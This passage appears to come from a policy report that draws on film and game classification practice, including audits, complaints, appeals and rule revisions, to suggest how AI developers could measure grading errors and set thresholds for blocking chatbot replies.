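The Board revoked 32 (70%) of the 46 Netflix decisions that it checked closely, but in 22 of those cases it changed only the consumer advice. It lowered eight ratings and raised two, so it changed the rating for 22% of the titles it checked. Neither this figure nor the 83% for IARC is an error rate for all titles, because the Board didn't choose which titles to check at random. The Board says that targeting produces more changes than random selection would.

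Dividing the changes by all decisions doesn't give a reliable error rate either. Ten out of 2,237 is 0.4%, but that would be the error rate only if every unchecked rating were right. The figure for accredited classifiers is slightly more reliable, because the Board gave all 2,958 of their decisions a general check before it picked 79 for closer study. But 27 out of 2,958, or 0.9%, is still a minimum. The Board had the equivalent of 4.6 full-time members that year, so it presumably didn't watch every title, and a quick look at a rating and its advice won't reveal a violent scene that the advice fails to mention.

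Comparing years can also mislead. The share of IARC checks that ended in revocation rose from 73% in 2023–24 to 83% in 2024–25. The tool may have got worse, or the checkers may have got better at picking suspicious games. A random sample in both years would have shown which. The same caution applies to any results from risk-based checks in the Classification Board's 2025–26 report, which its *Annual reports* page now lists.

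The choice of games to check also affects whether corrections tend to raise or lower ratings. The IARC checks raised 1,892 ratings and lowered 300, but checkers who look for gore and gambling are bound to find more ratings that are too low than too high.

Targeted checks are still a good way to fix mistakes. If 5% of all IARC ratings were wrong, checking 4,621 random games would have corrected about 230 ratings, whereas the targeted checks corrected 2,192. But the Board also needs random checks to know how many mistakes remain. Checking has not kept up with the companies' output. The Netflix tool made 79% more decisions than in the previous year, while close checks fell from 54 to 46. The Classification Board's *2026/27 Corporate Plan on a Page* lists inconsistent self-classification by industry as a key risk.

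A developer can combine checks of suspicious replies with checks of the rest if it samples at random within each group and weights each group's error rate by the group's size. Suppose a filter marks 10,000 of a million replies as suspicious. The developer regrades 500 of these and finds 50 wrong grades, then regrades 500 of the others and finds five. The error rates are 10% and 1%, so an estimated 1,000 of the suspicious replies and 9,900 of the others have wrong grades. The total is 10,900, or about 1.1% of all replies, and about nine in ten of these errors are among replies the filter didn't mark. Pooling the two samples without weighting them would give an error rate of 5.5%, because suspicious replies make up half of the regraded replies but only 1% of the total.

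Checkers make mistakes too. Before the Australian Board revokes an accredited classifier's rating, the Board's director must explain the grounds and give the classifier seven days to respond. A developer could give its graders a similar chance to respond, at least when a correction would count against them.

### Complaints

The Australian Board received 193 complaints about ratings or consumer advice in 2024–25, including 22 about the Netflix tool and 17 about the IARC tool. That is about one complaint for every 100 Netflix decisions and one for every 23,000 IARC decisions, although checkers found thousands of IARC ratings that needed changing. A Netflix series probably has far more viewers than an obscure mobile game has players, so the number of complaints depends heavily on audience size. As in the Netherlands, a low number is weak evidence of accuracy.

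Complaints about a chatbot would probably be biased towards leniency, because a user who is refused may be annoyed enough to report it, while someone who asks for and receives dangerous instructions has no reason to complain. A developer that relaxed its rules in response to every batch of complaints would keep making its chatbot more permissive, even if the chatbot was already too permissive.

### Appeals against film ratings

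CARA's appeals have a similar bias. Only a film's producer or distributor can appeal, and only for the next less restrictive rating, so a parent who thinks a PG-13 film should have been rated R cannot appeal.

The appeals board consists mainly of people from studios and cinema companies. Nine members must normally take part, including at least three from each group, and nobody may hear an appeal in which their company has an interest. Members watch the film, and then the film's representatives and CARA each have 15 minutes to argue their case. Members may vote to overturn a rating only if they find it "clearly erroneous", meaning clearly inconsistent with the standards for that rating.

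Overturning a rating takes a two-thirds majority, or six votes on a panel of nine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Famously secretive, MPAA pulls back the curtain on ratings* (2018). CARA announced that the appeals board tied in 2022 over the horror film *Infinity Pool*, so its NC-17 rating stood. The following year the board overturned the R rating of *Asteroid City*.

In Australia, a rating can be challenged as too strict or too lenient. The minister, the original applicant, the publisher or any "person aggrieved" by a decision can ask for a review. The Classification Review Board then makes a fresh decision by majority vote, without having to find that the first one was clearly wrong. In 2024–25 it completed two reviews and changed neither rating. Paramount had challenged the MA15+ for *Gladiator II*, and Bernard Gaynor, who was not the publisher, had challenged the unrestricted rating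 of the graphic memoir *Gender Queer*. The Federal Court had sent Gaynor's case back to the Review Board.

A fresh decision is more likely to correct a mistake because it doesn't favour the original rating. But in a borderline case it may only replace one defensible rating with another, as the split over the train footage suggests. CARA's test avoids such changes but leaves some wrong ratings in place. A developer could have two reviewers grade a disputed reply without seeing the original grade, then show them that grade and overturn it only if neither considers it defensible.

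### Appeals against a refused or filtered reply

A reviewer can grade a reply that a filter blocked after the model wrote it, but when the model refuses, there is no answer to grade and the reviewer can judge only the request. The developer could instead have the model write an answer privately, grade it, and show it to the user if it falls within the product's limits. This would help a nurse whose question about a safe dose sounded like a question about an overdose.

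The review of an appeal has to be quick. X Corp waited nearly eight weeks for its decision, but most chatbot users would give up within minutes. A second model could review each appeal immediately, and people could later check a random sample of the model's decisions and correct any rule that keeps causing wrong refusals.

Appeals also give a persistent user another chance to get dangerous content. CARA allows one appeal for each version of a film and two in total. A developer could set a similar limit for each conversation, counting a reworded request as another version. When an appeal seeks instructions that could cause serious harm, the developer should require a human specialist's approval before releasing anything.

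People other than the user may need a way to challenge a grade that is too low. A parent might find a sexual role-play on a child's phone, or a woman might learn that a chatbot helped a former partner to frighten her. Both have a better reason to object to the grade than the person who requested the reply. Australia's "person aggrieved" rule is a precedent, although outsiders will rarely see a private conversation.

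### Revising the rules and detecting drift

The BBFC revises its guidelines regularly, but Australia's current review is the first complete update since 1995. The Classification Board (2026) thinks the standards need only minor amendments.

Australia has changed individual rules in the meantime. Since September 2024, games that sell random rewards, such as "loot boxes", have needed at least an M, and games with simulated gambling have needed an R18+. In 2024–25 the IARC tool gave 7,501 games an R18+, compared with 1,944 the year before, although its total number of decisions rose by only 2%. The simulated gambling rule probably explains most of the increase, which someone who saw only the ratings could mistake for a sharp rise in violent or sexual content.

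An AI developer can separate a change in the rules from drift in how graders apply them by having old reference replies graded again. Suppose 100 replies all got a 3 last year. If today's graders use last year's rules, without seeing the old grades, and give 20 of the replies a 2, they have become more lenient. If a second, equally trained group uses the new rules and gives 50 of the replies a 2, the new rules account for roughly the other 30. The developer should retrain its graders before introducing the new rules, or the two changes will be hard to tell apart later.

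It should also mix some previously graded replies into the graders' ordinary work between revisions, and keep the original grades on file. If someone updates those grades whenever the graders' standard shifts, the reference set will drift with the graders and the test won't detect the shift.

### The costs of grading too low and too high

A stricter filter blocks more harmful replies but also more harmless ones, so a developer has to decide how bad it is to block a harmless reply compared with letting a harmful one through.

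The case for worrying more about grades that are too low is that the harm they allow can be permanent and can fall on people who had no choice. A child may not be able to forget a torture scene, and a developer can't take back instructions after someone has used them. A user who is wrongly refused can often reword the question or look elsewhere.

But high grades can also do serious harm. A teenager who describes abuse and receives a refusal may not ask anyone else for help, and someone who has taken too many pills may need an answer immediately. If a grader treats certain dialects or any mention of sexuality as severe, the same groups will get most of the wrongful refusals. Frequent refusals may also drive users to a chatbot with no safeguards.

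A developer can set a threshold for blocking replies based on how bad it considers each kind of error. Let L be the loss from passing a harmful reply, H the loss from blocking a harmless one, and p the probability that a particular reply is harmful. Blocking has the lower expected loss when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × H, that is, when p is above H ÷ (H + L).

| Invented example | Cost of passing a harmful reply, compared with blocking a harmless one | Block when the probability of harm exceeds |
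|---|---|---|
| A gory story for an adult | Equal | 50% |
| A gory story for a child | 4 times as high | 20% |
| Possible instructions for a nerve agent | 9,999 times as high | 0.01% |

Nobody can measure these harms exactly, but writing down a ratio lets other people challenge it. Among replies just above the extremely cautious threshold in the last row, the filter blocks nearly 10,000 harmless ones for each dangerous one, and many of the users affected will be chemistry students and their teachers. The developer may decide that this is justified, but it should then give those users a good way to appeal.

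This caution belongs in the threshold, not in the grades. The Netflix trial mixed the two by counting some ratings that were too high as successes. If a developer's graders raise every doubtful 2 to a 3 and the developer also sets its filter to block doubtful cases, it counts the same risk twice. It also can no longer choose a different threshold for another product, because nobody can tell afterwards which 3s were really 2s.
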